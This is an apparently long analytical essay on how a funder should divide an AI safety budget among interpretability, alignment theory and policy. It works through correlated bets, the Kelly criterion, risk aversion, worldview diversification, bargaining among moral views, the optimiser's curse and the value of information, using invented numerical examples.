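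The calculations of budget shares assumed that success in one bet doesn't reduce the value of another. That assumption fails if one success is enough to make advanced AI safe. Suppose, with new numbers for the earlier example, that full funding gives interpretability a 0.3 chance of success and alignment theory a 0.2 chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.3 + 0.2 minus the chance that both do, because the sum counts that case twice.

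Suppose interpretability has a 0.3 chance of success and theory has a 0.2 chance. If they face unrelated obstacles, both succeed with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.44. If interpretability works only when future systems resemble today's models, and theory works only when they don't, the two can never both succeed, and the chance is 0.5. If theory works only on systems so simple that interpretability would work on them too, theory succeeds only when interpretability does, so funding it leaves the chance at 0.3.

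In all of these cases, the bets are substitutes, meaning that success in one lowers the value of success in the other. They would be complements if success in one raised the value of success in the other. For instance, researchers might need theory to establish which internal features make a model safe, and interpretability to check whether a real model has them. Both bets must then succeed, and the chance of that is only 0.06 if they are independent.

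To turn these chances into budget shares, suppose the funder has $100 million in total and fully funding each bet costs $100 million. Suppose also that each chance grows with the square root of the money spent on that bet, so $25 million gives half the chance that full funding would.

| Relation between the bets | Chance with both at full funding | Best split, interpretability / theory, $ million | Chance with that split |
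|---|---|---|---|
| They work in exclusive scenarios | 0.50 | 69 / 31 | 0.36 |
| They are independent | 0.44 | 77 / 23 | 0.33 |
| Theory works only where interpretability does | 0.30 | 100 / 0 | 0.30 |
| They are independent and both must succeed | 0.06 | 50 / 50 | 0.03 |

If at most one of the strategies can succeed, the best split is in proportion to their squared weights. If their successes are independent, $8 million shifts from theory to interpretability, because some of theory's successes would be redundant. When both must succeed, the best split is equal even though interpretability is more likely to work, because raising either chance by 1% raises their product by 1%.

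The splits between substitutes still depend on diminishing returns. If each chance grew in direct proportion to the money, the funder should put everything into interpretability in all three cases where one success is enough. An even split between independent bets would give 0.15 + 0.10 − 0.015 = 0.235, compared with 0.3 for interpretability alone. Low correlation is therefore not a sufficient reason to split a budget, but it helps the funder choose a second bet once the first has enough money. A bet with a 0.2 chance of success adds 0.2 if it works only where interpretability fails, while a bet with a 0.25 chance adds nothing if it works only where interpretability also works. With complements, however, a funder who gives everything to one of them achieves nothing under any of these curves.

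### The portfolio arguments of 2017

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna recommended that research teams start from different assumptions, which makes it more likely that "at least some of us will be right". For example, researchers who expect future AI to use algorithms similar to today's can test current systems, while those who doubt this have more reason to work from first principles. They also disagree about whether to define a concept such as harm directly or let a system learn it from human feedback, and about whether advanced AI will be a single agent or many separately trained parts that can check one another.

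Krakovna defended the controversial work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the grounds that a line of research is worthwhile if it covers reasonable assumptions that nobody else is exploring. She also suggested that grantmakers could hold a lottery among proposals that pass a quality filter.

Her argument is strongest when the assumptions are mutually exclusive, because research on one not yet covered then adds its full probability of success to the total. But they aren't fully exclusive. She points out that researchers may learn general lessons from tests on current systems even if future systems are different. She also doesn't assign probabilities to the assumptions, so a funder can't use her list of gaps to decide whether to spend $1 million or $30 million on filling one.

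In a talk, Cotton-Barratt (2017) considered four scenarios, in which transformative AI arrives within 10 years, in 10 to 25, in 25 to 60, or later. If it arrives within 10 years, there is no time to complete a degree and a doctorate, so only people who are already well placed can do much. In 10 to 25 years, people can build careers and whole academic fields. For arrival in 25 to 60 years, he favoured solid foundations, and for later dates, broad institutions that would help future people deal with problems nobody can yet foresee.

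Cotton-Barratt thought it was a mistake to work only on the most likely scenario, because a year of work may achieve more in a less likely one, an effect he called leverage. Ranking scenarios by probability times leverage is better, but leverage falls as people take the best opportunities. He therefore wanted the community to discuss probability, leverage and diminishing returns together, agree on a portfolio, and let individuals correct departures from it. This approach applies the equal-marginal-return rule to mutually exclusive scenarios, and it doesn't depend on risk aversion.

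He also warned that work aimed at one scenario can do harm if another occurs. If a campaign announced that AI would definitely arrive in five years and it took 25, people would be unwilling to listen when it mattered. He argued that most projects should have a main scenario in mind but check that they don't do harm in the others.

Cotton-Barratt opposed looking only for work that is good in every scenario, because people notice some of the best opportunities only when they picture a specific situation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by contrast, recommends prioritising investments that help across scenarios, such as evaluation standards and monitoring infrastructure. Suppose monitoring would lower the risk by 0.10 points in every scenario, and a crash programme would lower it by 0.30 points if AI arrives soon and otherwise do nothing. If the early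 scenario has a probability of 0.4, the crash programme's expected reduction is 0.12 points, which is more than monitoring's, but at a probability of 0.3 it is 0.09, which is less. Work that helps in every scenario has more predictable results, but a funder maximising expected value should choose it only when its average benefit is higher. The publication also cautions that many of the preparations it describes may not mature in time if human-level AI arrives by 2026–2029, as some laboratory leaders forecast, so funding them is partly a bet on longer timelines.

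### Are the bets really uncorrelated?

The prospect of large gifts from AI companies' employees prompted a newer argument for diversifying in 2026. The argument is that as money goes from scarce to plentiful, the main danger shifts from funding the wrong projects to missing whole kinds of work because evaluators don't know how to judge them. On this view, funders should make uncorrelated bets on approaches with different methods and worldviews, such as citizens' assemblies and interpretability.

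Different approaches can still fail for the same reason. Suppose interpretability and theory can help only if AI companies adopt the results, which has a probability of 0.5. If the companies do, interpretability works with probability 0.6 and theory with probability 0.4, independently. Their overall chances of success are still 0.3 and 0.2. If those successes were independent, the chance of at least one would be 0.44, but because both depend on adoption, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.38. Theory therefore adds only 0.08 to interpretability's 0.3, instead of 0.14. Adding more technical bets that depend on adoption could not raise the total above 0.5. Policy research that raised the probability of adoption from 0.5 to 0.6 would add 0.076 to the 0.38, almost as much as the theory programme adds.

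*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines shared failures most directly. It starts from defence in depth, which means using several protections so that the failure of one need not be fatal. If ten protections each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but still 0.1 if they always fail together, in which case nine of the protections are redundant.

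Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI systems against seven conditions under which they might fail. One condition is that developers can't or won't accept a safety tax, meaning the sacrifice, often in performance, needed to make a system safe. Another is a sudden or extreme jump in AI capabilities. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses but also differ notably. Their analysis was theoretical, so it provides no correlations for a funder to use in the calculation above. It also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which Dung and Mai consider promising additional layers because they work so differently from the seven techniques.

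They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual conditions to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. Some techniques may also be impossible to combine in practice. Companies can easily combine training on human feedback with methods that adjust a model's internal representations. But training AI systems to debate each other before a human judge assumes that the systems acquire their capabilities and alignment in the same process, which is not how companies now build them. Such a technique may be worth keeping in reserve in case the usual training methods run into trouble, but it isn't yet an extra layer of protection.

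Leicht sees a similar problem in political funding. Only a few safety organisations in Washington can use large donations, and he thinks they have largely made the same tactical bet. They expect to get better legislation by waiting, and they have joined a very broad alliance against federal limits on state AI laws. When Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a bill that combined federal safety rules with such limits, prominent safety groups rejected it, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. A donor who had divided money among these groups would mostly have funded a single strategy. Leicht wants donors to build organisations with other tactics and political allies before the money arrives.

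Here, at least, the correlation rests on observed behaviour. But it is one episode, Leicht admits that he liked the bill, and he thinks the bill would probably have failed anyway. Rival political strategies can also undermine each other. A safety group that welcomes a compromise may weaken the bargaining position of another that is holding out for a stronger law.

There is also a case for concentrating funds. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, danieleth argues that politicians previously had good reason not to alienate the technology industry, but that the Public First network of political action committees may now let them side with supporters of AI regulation and still find substantial backing. If politicians respond only to a network big enough to protect them, dividing money among many small groups could waste it.

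### The Kelly criterion

Another argument for spreading money comes from gambling. In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of her wealth a gambler should stake on a favourable bet that she can repeat many times.

Suppose a bettor wins an even-money bet 60% of the time. Staking everything in each round gives the highest expected wealth, which grows by a factor of 1.2 per round and reaches about 6.2 times the original sum after ten. But she has any money left only if she wins all ten rounds, which has a probability of 0.6%. Kelly's rule is to stake the fraction f of her wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, 0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. Over a long series of bets, her wealth will then almost certainly grow by about 2% per round, and no other fixed fraction does better.

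The logarithm appears because each round multiplies the wealth left from the previous one. Taking logarithms turns the product of many results into a sum, and chance tends to even out in long sums. In a race with several horses, a gambler who must stake all her wealth should bet on each horse in proportion to its probability of winning. This rule resembles the 50/30/20 split among theory, interpretability and policy, but the logarithm in that example described how much each additional dollar of research achieves.

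Grants lack the features that make Kelly's rule work. The grant money is gone whether or not theory succeeds, and success doesn't pay the funder winnings to stake on the next programme. AI risk is also a single outcome that everyone shares, while Kelly's rule maximises growth over a long series of bets. A gambler who gets only one bet and values every dollar equally should stake everything on the 60% chance. Success in research may attract new donors and scientists, which brings back a little compounding, but far less than reinvesting all one's winnings would.

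Kelly's reasoning fits the donor's wealth much better, because wealth compounds until the donor gives it away. Lewars notes that many employees of AI companies hold most of their wealth in one company's stock, and that semiconductor and AI hardware stocks lost more than $1 trillion of value in July 2026. If AI valuations crash, much of the funding for effective altruist causes falls at once. He adds that a donated dollar would then be worth the most. This is less certain for AI safety, because slower AI progress might cause the crash and would also make the work less urgent.

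### Aversion to risk

A funder could also reject the assumption that only expected value matters. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes three attitudes that people call risk aversion: wanting to avoid the worst states of the world, disliking the chance that one's own actions do no good or cause harm, and disliking bets with unclear odds (ambiguity aversion).

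Risk-averse people give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended this as rational. Snowden replies that when a choice affects other people's welfare, one should maximise expected welfare instead.

The dispute makes no difference in the simplest model of AI risk, where the only possible outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe. Anyone who prefers no catastrophe wants to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, however cautious they are. Theory and policy both leave its probability at 9.95%, so even a very cautious funder has no reason to choose between them. Caution matters when outcomes have more than two levels of value, for example when a donor compares preventing extinction with making a good future better. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) suggest in *On the desire to make a difference* that one might expect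 caution to strengthen the case for work on catastrophes, though in general it can strengthen or weaken it. Caution also doesn't always favour splitting one's own money. If everyone else has backed interpretability, a cautious donor may do best to put the whole gift into theory, as insurance.

Ambiguity aversion can justify splitting the budget when one approach's odds rise as the other's fall. Suppose one approach works only if future AI resembles today's models and another only if it doesn't, and experts put the probability of resemblance anywhere from 25% to 75%. If the funder backs only one approach, its chance of working could be as low as 25%. With constant returns and equal stakes, putting half the money on each gives the same expected result whichever expert is right. If the approaches could both have low odds, splitting removes none of the ambiguity.

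Wanting to be sure that one's own money did some good is a more direct reason to diversify. Greaves and colleagues describe Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give to malaria nets or deworming. He thinks nets are slightly better in expectation but gives each charity a 50% chance of doing no good. If he supports only one, he has a 50% chance of achieving nothing. Splitting the money reduces that chance to perhaps 25%. The same attitude would lead a funder to spread its grants across AI safety, but it is also a reason to leave the field. Greaves told 80,000 Hours that people who want to be certain of making a difference shouldn't work on extinction risk, because the chance that their contribution is decisive is tiny.

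Greaves and colleagues object that this attitude can lead people to choose what is worse for the world. In one of their examples, a coin toss determines how good the world will be, and an agent must choose between doing nothing, A and B.

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

A and B each give the world a 50% chance of an outcome worth 10. Otherwise A gives 20 and B gives 20 + x, where x is positive, so B is better. But compared with doing nothing, A is certain to add 10, while B has an equal chance of adding nothing or 20 + x. Someone who dislikes risk in their own contribution will choose A if x is small enough. If they value their contribution by its square root, they will choose A for every x below 20. When x is just under 20, they give up a 50% chance of almost 40 for a 50% chance of 20.

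The harm can grow when several people think this way. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing x lives, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are anticorrelated, so if both men choose them, exactly one succeeds and four lives are saved. If each wants to be sure of his own contribution, both choose the safe project, and together they save the equivalent of only 4 − 2x lives. With the square-root valuation, both would choose the safe project for any x below 1, so they could do little more than two lives' worth of good instead of four. Two AI funders would be in the same position if one could back research that works only when future systems resemble today's, and the other could back research that works only when they don't. To cover both scenarios, each funder has to accept that its own grants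 may achieve nothing.

Greaves and colleagues leave open whether caring about one's own part in events also has moral value, and claim only that it is not purely benevolent. *Better difference-making views* responds to such objections by proposing several repairs. One is to sort each option's possible results from worst to best before comparing them, so that it no longer matters which result goes with heads and which with tails. Doing nothing then gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 20 + x. A improves on doing nothing by 10 and 10, B by 10 and 10 + x, and the agent correctly chooses B. But this repair also removes the funder's reason for preferring the policy proposal to theory, which was that the proposal is more likely to achieve something. Once the funder sorts the results, the two grants are equivalent, because each lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9.95%.

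## Dividing a budget when people disagree about the odds

So far, almost every bet has had one agreed probability of success. A funder who gives alignment theory a 0.2 chance of working can put that number into the calculation. Choosing is harder when two well-informed advisers look at the same research and one says 0.4 while the other says 0.05. The funder then doesn't know which odds to use, and may have to commit the money before anyone can settle the disagreement.

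### Two disagreements that reorder the bets

People in the field do disagree this much about how hard alignment is. In early 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put policy and public communication ahead of its technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. A few weeks earlier, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had argued in *AI is easy to control* that the problem is much more manageable because developers can inspect and adjust an AI system in ways nobody can with a human brain.

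They also disagree about whether policy can slow AI development. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training their strongest models for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. Sceptics doubt that a government would keep a moratorium in place while rivals abroad carried on.

Suppose the policy money in the running example goes to rules that would slow development. The table uses invented numbers to show how many percentage points of risk the next $10 million would remove under each combination of views.

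| View | Interpretability | Theory | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is manageable; governments can slow AI | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Alignment is manageable; governments can't | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Alignment is very hard; governments can slow AI | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Alignment is very hard; governments can't | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0 |

Each bet ranks first in at least one row. Extra time is worth most when the technical problem is hard, so for someone who thinks it is, policy ranks first or last depending on what they believe about governments. Someone who thinks alignment is manageable would give the next dollar to interpretability whatever they believe about governments.

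### Averaging the odds or sharing the money

A funder is dividing a budget between two bets, A and B, that are equally valuable if they succeed. One adviser, Ana, gives A a 40% chance of success and B a 10% chance. The other, Boris, gives A 5% and B 45%. The funder trusts them equally.

The funder could average the advisers' probabilities and then optimise. The averages are 22.5% for A and 27.5% for B, so if returns are constant, the whole budget goes to B. Or the funder could let each adviser decide how to spend half the money. Ana would fund A and Boris would fund B, so A and B would each get half the budget.

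By the averaged odds, putting everything on B produces 0.275 expected successes and the even split produces 0.25, about 9% fewer. Ana and Boris both expect 0.25 from the split, but Ana expects only 0.10 from B alone, while Boris expects 0.45.

The return curve determines how much the two rules differ. In this table, each adviser divides their half as they think best, ignoring what the other buys.

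| Results grow with | Averaged odds, A / B, % | Equal shares, A / B, % |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of spending | 45 / 55 | 45 / 55 |
| Square root of spending | 40 / 60 | 48 / 52 |
| Spending to the power 0.9 | 12 / 88 | 50 / 50 |
| Spending itself (constant returns) | 0 / 100 | 50 / 50 |

The exact agreement in the top row depends on Ana and Boris being equally optimistic overall, meaning that each person's two probabilities add up to 50%. At the bottom of the table, averaging is very sensitive to how much the funder trusts each person. If the funder trusted Ana 58% and Boris 42%, averaging would move the whole budget from B to A, whereas the sharing rule would raise A's share only from 50% to 58%.

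If Ana and Boris disagree about facts, there is a strong case for averaging their estimates, because the average is then the funder's own probability and any other rule gives up some expected risk reduction. But averaging gives the most influence to whoever claims the highest stakes. If Boris says that B would be a thousand times as valuable as A, and the funder trusts him only 1%, B's expected value is still about eleven times A's, so B gets the whole budget. Under the sharing rule, Boris would direct 1% of it.

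### Worldview diversification

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote the best-known case for sharing a budget, *Worldview Diversification* (2016), to explain why the organisation funded such different causes. He uses "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. They combine factual claims, moral values and opinions about method, such as how far to trust a calculation built on guesses.

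Karnofsky begins with the case against his own policy. GiveWell estimated that a malaria charity could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages could spare over 200 hens from them per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25% better, that is equivalent to 100 hen-years per dollar. The campaigns therefore do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the charity if a hen's year is worth as much as a human's, though they do none if hens don't matter. With a gap that large, even a 1% chance that hens count equally would justify giving the campaigns the whole budget. Karnofsky accepts that a philanthropist should be neutral about risk.

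Karnofsky's reply depends on two conditions. Several worldviews must be highly plausible, and returns within each must diminish strongly. As a rough guess for causes such as AI risk, he suggested that ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget achieves X in nine of them and 5X in the best one. Putting everything into the best achieves 10X, but spreading the money evenly achieves 5X + 9X = 14X. If ten times the money does twice the good at every scale, the ideal split gives the best worldview about 53% of the money and achieves about 15.7X. This is ordinary optimisation of expected value, and Karnofsky says the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude.

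In 2016 he guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year, for about a decade, could fund the best opportunities in such a cause, and that returns would fall sharply beyond that. Coefficient plans to commit many times that annual amount in 2026, so either his guess was wrong for AI or the problem has grown.

Karnofsky has another argument that doesn't require comparing the worldviews. He imagines people with different values negotiating before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more money than the others will spend some of it on the others' causes. On his curve, a rich person who gives away nine tenths of the money loses only half of what it would have achieved for their own cause, while the others gain far more than they could have managed alone. He proposes that a large funder act as if it had made this agreement.

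This reasoning is most useful where averaging has no clear meaning, because the result can depend on the unit of measurement and the odds don't determine which unit to use. Suppose a funder gives even odds that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human or for nothing. In human units, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, and the campaigns come out 50 times better than the malaria charity. In chicken units, a human is worth either 100 chickens or infinitely many, so the average is infinite and the malaria charity comes out ahead.

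The three AI bets don't have this problem, because all of them aim to lower the same probability. Ana and Boris could in principle find out who was right. A funder who divides money among theory, interpretability and policy therefore can't use the moral argument for splitting it. The remaining reasons to split are diminishing returns and the funder's distrust of its own estimates. Karnofsky also thought worldview diversification made no sense for an individual who gives $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

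### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others suggested treating moral theories as delegates to an imaginary parliament, with more delegates for the theories a person finds more credible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, made the idea precise by having the delegates bargain instead of vote. They use the Nash solution, which selects the option with the largest product of the delegates' gains. A delegate's gain is how much better it does than it would if the talks failed.

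Suppose a coin toss will decide whether Ana or Boris controls the whole budget if they can't agree. Each then expects 0.25 if talks fail, the same as from an even split, so they have nothing to gain by bargaining if A and B are the only options. Suppose there is also a bet C that both think has a 35% chance. They still expect 0.25 each if each spends half the money on their favourite, but 0.35 each if they agree to put everything into C, which is the Nash solution. They would also choose C if they averaged their odds. With fixed shares, C gets no money because it is neither person's first choice.

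Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant give a starker example in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. Jane is torn between a theory on which she should fund fertility treatment and one on which she should fund contraception. If she splits her savings between them, the number of births stays the same, so she might as well have given nothing. On either theory, funding malaria nets would be better. An AI funder would waste money in the same way by paying for campaigns for and against the same bill.

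Kaczmarek and colleagues want to preserve the intuition that someone with 30% confidence in a theory should spend 30% of their resources as it recommends. They point out that the rule gives no guidance on choices that can't be split, such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley. Following it can also defeat the aims of every theory involved. In one of their cases, giraffes are trapped in one mine shaft and canaries in another, and partly blocking both shafts against a flood kills all the animals. Similarly, if two research programmes each need the whole budget to get started, splitting it means neither can start. They propose treating the theories as parties that bargain with each other. Lloyd has also worked out a version in which each theory is treated as owning part of a person's resources and can trade or sign contracts with the others.

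Bargaining recovers the missed gains from trade, but it doesn't determine each theory's initial share of the resources. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) sets these shares in proportion to the person's credence (degree of belief) in each theory. Critics object that a theory of moral uncertainty should derive this proportion rather than assume it.

Equal shares depend on how the funder counts views. If Ana has a colleague who differs from her on one detail and the funder counts them as two views, A's share rises from a half to two thirds. Setting shares by credence avoids this, because Ana and her colleague would split one credence. But then the funder has to decide how credible Ana's camp is, which is about as hard as choosing the odds.

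The Nash solution has other weaknesses. It depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that it can also depend on whether the delegates bargain over all of a person's decisions together or one at a time. They leave open whether bargaining is better than a suitable form of averaging.

### The same beliefs under different rules

Rethink Priorities built a Moral Parliament Tool that shows how much the choice of decision rule matters. Users choose the delegates, the projects and the rule. A project's score under each worldview depends on whom it benefits, when they live, what kind of good they receive and how risky the project is.

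In one test, the researchers filled the parliament with delegates meant to resemble the effective altruism community, about two thirds of them utilitarians, and gave them nine invented projects to fund in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. Following the most credible worldview sent the money to catastrophic risk. Maximising the credence-weighted average funded AI and shrimp welfare. Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare, while approval voting, Nash bargaining and a market in which each worldview spends its own share spread the money widely.

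The results also depended on what was assumed about the projects. One invented project raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. When the researchers multiplied its assumed benefits by ten, it went from doing poorly to being a favourite under both the weighted average and Nash bargaining, but approval voting still did not select it. The projects were invented to bring out differences between worldviews, so the test is better evidence about the rules than about where to give.

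Rethink Priorities also has a Portfolio Builder, which finds the best way to divide a budget among three broad causes for a given set of return curves and attitudes to risk. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that a real assessment would also have to account for how the outcomes of projects depend on one another and what other funders will do.

Rethink Priorities' most ambitious model is behind the Cross-Cause Fund, which opened in May 2026. As the *Methodology* explains, the model allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million and lowers a fund's score as that fund receives money. Six methods of combining worldviews (nine at launch) each divide the whole budget, and the final recommendation is an average of the six, weighted by the researchers' confidence in each method. Averaging keeps any single method from determining the recommendation, but it requires choosing another set of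 weights.

A reader of Rethink Priorities' announcement worried about who chooses the model's inputs, since by his count half the research team had been strong advocates of animal welfare. Marcus Davis, who leads the organisation, disputed the count and asked critics to point to specific inputs. The inputs are all public, which makes a biased number easier to find, although few donors will have the time to look. The model is also too coarse for the three AI bets. At launch it had one fund for AI safety, so donors could use it to decide how much to spend on the field but not how to divide money within it.

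### What Coefficient Giving does now

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes how the organisation currently divides its money among four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals in its moral concern. The organisation says it has no precise formula, but it generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, without converting them to a common measure. It accepts that this does not maximise impact by any single standard, and would reconsider if it came to believe that one worldview overwhelmingly dominated.

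In 2016, Karnofsky's case for dividing a budget among worldviews began with expected value and diminishing returns, and he was unsure whether the worldviews could be compared. Coefficient Giving now considers the lack of a shared scale for comparing them the most compelling reason to divide the budget, though it concedes that this position is controversial in philosophy.

In practice, Coefficient Giving is expanding in several directions at once. Alongside its plans for AI, it has committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in global health. In *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, Davis complains that people often divide money between causes by intuition or by a "vibes-based" split. He has an interest in saying so because he is promoting an alternative, but outsiders can't calculate the shares from Coefficient's own account.

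Theory, interpretability and AI policy all belong mainly to the catastrophic risk worldview. Dividing the budget by worldview therefore helps decide how much AI safety receives as a whole, but grantmakers still have to use their ordinary judgement to split that amount among the three.

### The optimiser's curse

If the funder averages everyone's odds and picks the bet with the highest estimate, that estimate will probably be too high, even if nobody is biased. Estimates contain errors, and a bet is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

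Suppose ten bets are each worth exactly 0.05 points of risk reduction, and the estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, so the bet with that estimate appears to be worth about 0.08. A funder who chooses it will be disappointed but will have lost nothing, since the other nine were no better.

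The curse is serious when some estimates are noisier than others, because the noisiest are the most likely to be far too high. The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, the value one would have expected such a bet to have before studying it. If the true values of bets vary around the prior with standard deviation t, and the estimate's error has standard deviation s, one keeps the fraction t²/(t² + s²) of the gap between the estimate and the prior.

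Suppose the prior is 0.05 and t is 0.02. Interpretability has an estimate of 0.07 with an error of 0.01, because researchers can test it on existing models. Theory has an estimate of 0.11 with an error of 0.06. The funder keeps 80% of interpretability's gap from the prior, which gives 0.066, but only 10% of theory's, which gives 0.056. With square-root returns, shrinking the estimates cuts theory's share of the budget from 71% to 42%. With constant returns, it moves the whole budget from theory to interpretability.

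If the estimates are all equally noisy, shrinking them doesn't change their order but brings the shares closer together. Under square-root returns, two bets estimated at 0.08 and 0.04 would split the money 80/20. If the funder moves each estimate halfway toward 0.05, the estimates become 0.065 and 0.045 and the split becomes 68/32.

A prior is hard to set for AI safety because there is no record of how much past alignment research lowered the risk of catastrophe, whereas a malaria programme can draw on many past trials. A prior that is too narrow will also shrink the estimated value of a rare bet that really is exceptional by too much. Karnofsky thought an adjustment of this kind should reduce his 10,000-fold gap between hens and people, but couldn't say by how much. Rethink Priorities lets sceptical worldviews discount simulated results above the 97.5th percentile, and calls the threshold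 a judgement call. In earlier work, it estimated how uncertainty grows with a forecast's time horizon, which would justify shrinking long-term estimates more.

The curse also affects the choice between averaging and fixed shares. Averaging gives the most money to the view with the highest estimates, and very high estimates are the most likely to contain large errors. Fixed shares limit how much money one exaggerated estimate can misdirect, but shrinking the estimates addresses the error more directly and still lets strong evidence change the allocation.

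### When no probability seems defensible

Sometimes a funder can't defend a prior or say how far to trust Ana. Economists and planners call this deep uncertainty. A funder averse to ambiguity could choose the plan with the best worst-case result across all the views. For bets A and B, that is the even split, which both advisers value at 0.25. The funder could instead minimise the largest regret, where regret is how far a plan falls short of the best possible plan if a given view is right. This puts 43% of the budget on A and 57% on B, because Boris would lose more than Ana if his favourite went unfunded.

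The worst-case rule no longer favours any plan if a third adviser gives both bets a 1% chance, because the worst result is then 0.01 however the funder divides the money. This happens even though the third adviser doesn't favour either bet. The adviser doesn't affect the regret rule's choice, but adding a new bet can change how that rule ranks the old ones.

Probabilities still matter when a funder avoids using them. Under constant returns, an even split between A and B maximises expected value only if the funder trusts Ana exactly 57%. At any other level of trust, putting all the money on one of the two bets has a higher expected value, and a funder who splits it gives up some of that value to avoid having to say which bet is better.

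A funder often needs only a rough range for how much to trust each adviser. Putting the whole budget into C has the highest expected value for any level of trust in Ana between 29% and 86%. A funder who is sure only that both advisers deserve to be taken seriously can therefore fund C without justifying an exact figure.

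## When to spend: learning, waiting and AI timelines

A funder who can't tell whether Ana or Boris is right could spend a little of the budget finding out before committing the rest. Whether that helps depends on how much the answer would change the later grants and whether it arrives in time.

### What information is worth

Suppose (with invented numbers) that established interpretability work lowers AI risk by 0.05 percentage points for every $10 million. A new research agenda has a 1 in 4 chance of lowering it by 0.12 points per $10 million, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected reduction is 0.03 points per $10 million, so a funder who has to choose today should back interpretability.

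Now suppose a $10 million pilot study would show for certain whether the new agenda works. The funder would then back the agenda if it works and interpretability if it doesn't, so each later $10 million would achieve 1/4 × 0.12 + 3/4 × 0.05 = 0.0675 points on average. That is 0.0175 points more than interpretability alone would achieve. This gain is the value of information, the expected improvement in a later decision from learning something first.

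Spending $10 million on the pilot instead of interpretability gives up 0.05 points. If returns are constant and the funder has $90 million left, the pilot adds 9 × 0.0175 = 0.16 points, about three times the loss. With only $20 million left, it adds 0.035 points and the funder should skip it, unless other donors would also act on the result. Exploring new strategies therefore makes most sense early on, when there is still a lot of money to spend, and a funder making its last grant should choose the best strategy it already knows.

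Funders can also spend in stages, learning from each stage before paying for the next. Astral Codex Ten reports that Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale. At those maximums, Coefficient could develop ten ideas with the money it would spend on one full-scale organisation.

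### Which bet to try first

In 1979, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out the best order for trying uncertain options when only the best result counts. In his model, each option is a closed box that costs a known amount to open and contains an unknown prize. The searcher can stop at any time and keep the best prize found so far. Research is similar when one good method would replace all the others.

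Suppose a box costs c to open and contains a prize R with probability p, and otherwise nothing. A searcher who already holds a prize worth z gains R − z if the box contains the prize, so opening it is worthwhile if p × (R − z) is greater than c. The two are equal when z = R − c/p, which Weitzman called the box's reservation value. His rule is to open the box with the highest reservation value first, and to stop once the best prize found is worth more than the reservation value of every remaining box.

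Two new bets each cost 1. Bet A pays 10 with probability 0.5, and bet B pays 30 with probability 0.1. On its own, A has an expected net payoff of 4, and B has one of 2. But A's reservation value is 10 − 1/0.5 = 8, while B's is 30 − 1/0.1 = 20, so B comes first under Weitzman's rule.

If the funder starts with B, there is a 1 in 10 chance of winning 30 and stopping. Otherwise the funder goes on to A, which is worth 4. The expected total is −1 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6. If the funder starts with A, B is worth trying whatever happens, because even after a win of 10, a 10% chance of gaining another 20 is worth more than the 1 it costs. The funder ends up with the same best prize in either order, worth 7.5 on average. Starting with A always costs 2, because the funder tries both, and this leaves 5.5. Starting with B costs only 1.9 on average, because the funder saves the cost of A one time in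 ten.

The rule favours long shots because a success there ends the search. It applies only when the best result is the only one that counts. If the payoffs of A and B added up, the funder should pay for both and the order wouldn't matter.

### Slow and ambiguous results

A deadline easily removes Weitzman's small advantage of 0.1. Let s be the probability that the first bet produces results early enough for the funder to try the second. Starting with A is worth 4 + 1.5s and starting with B is worth 2 + 3.6s, so B should come first only if s is above about 95%. An AI safety agenda may take years to show results, so few people would claim to be that sure of having time for a second attempt.

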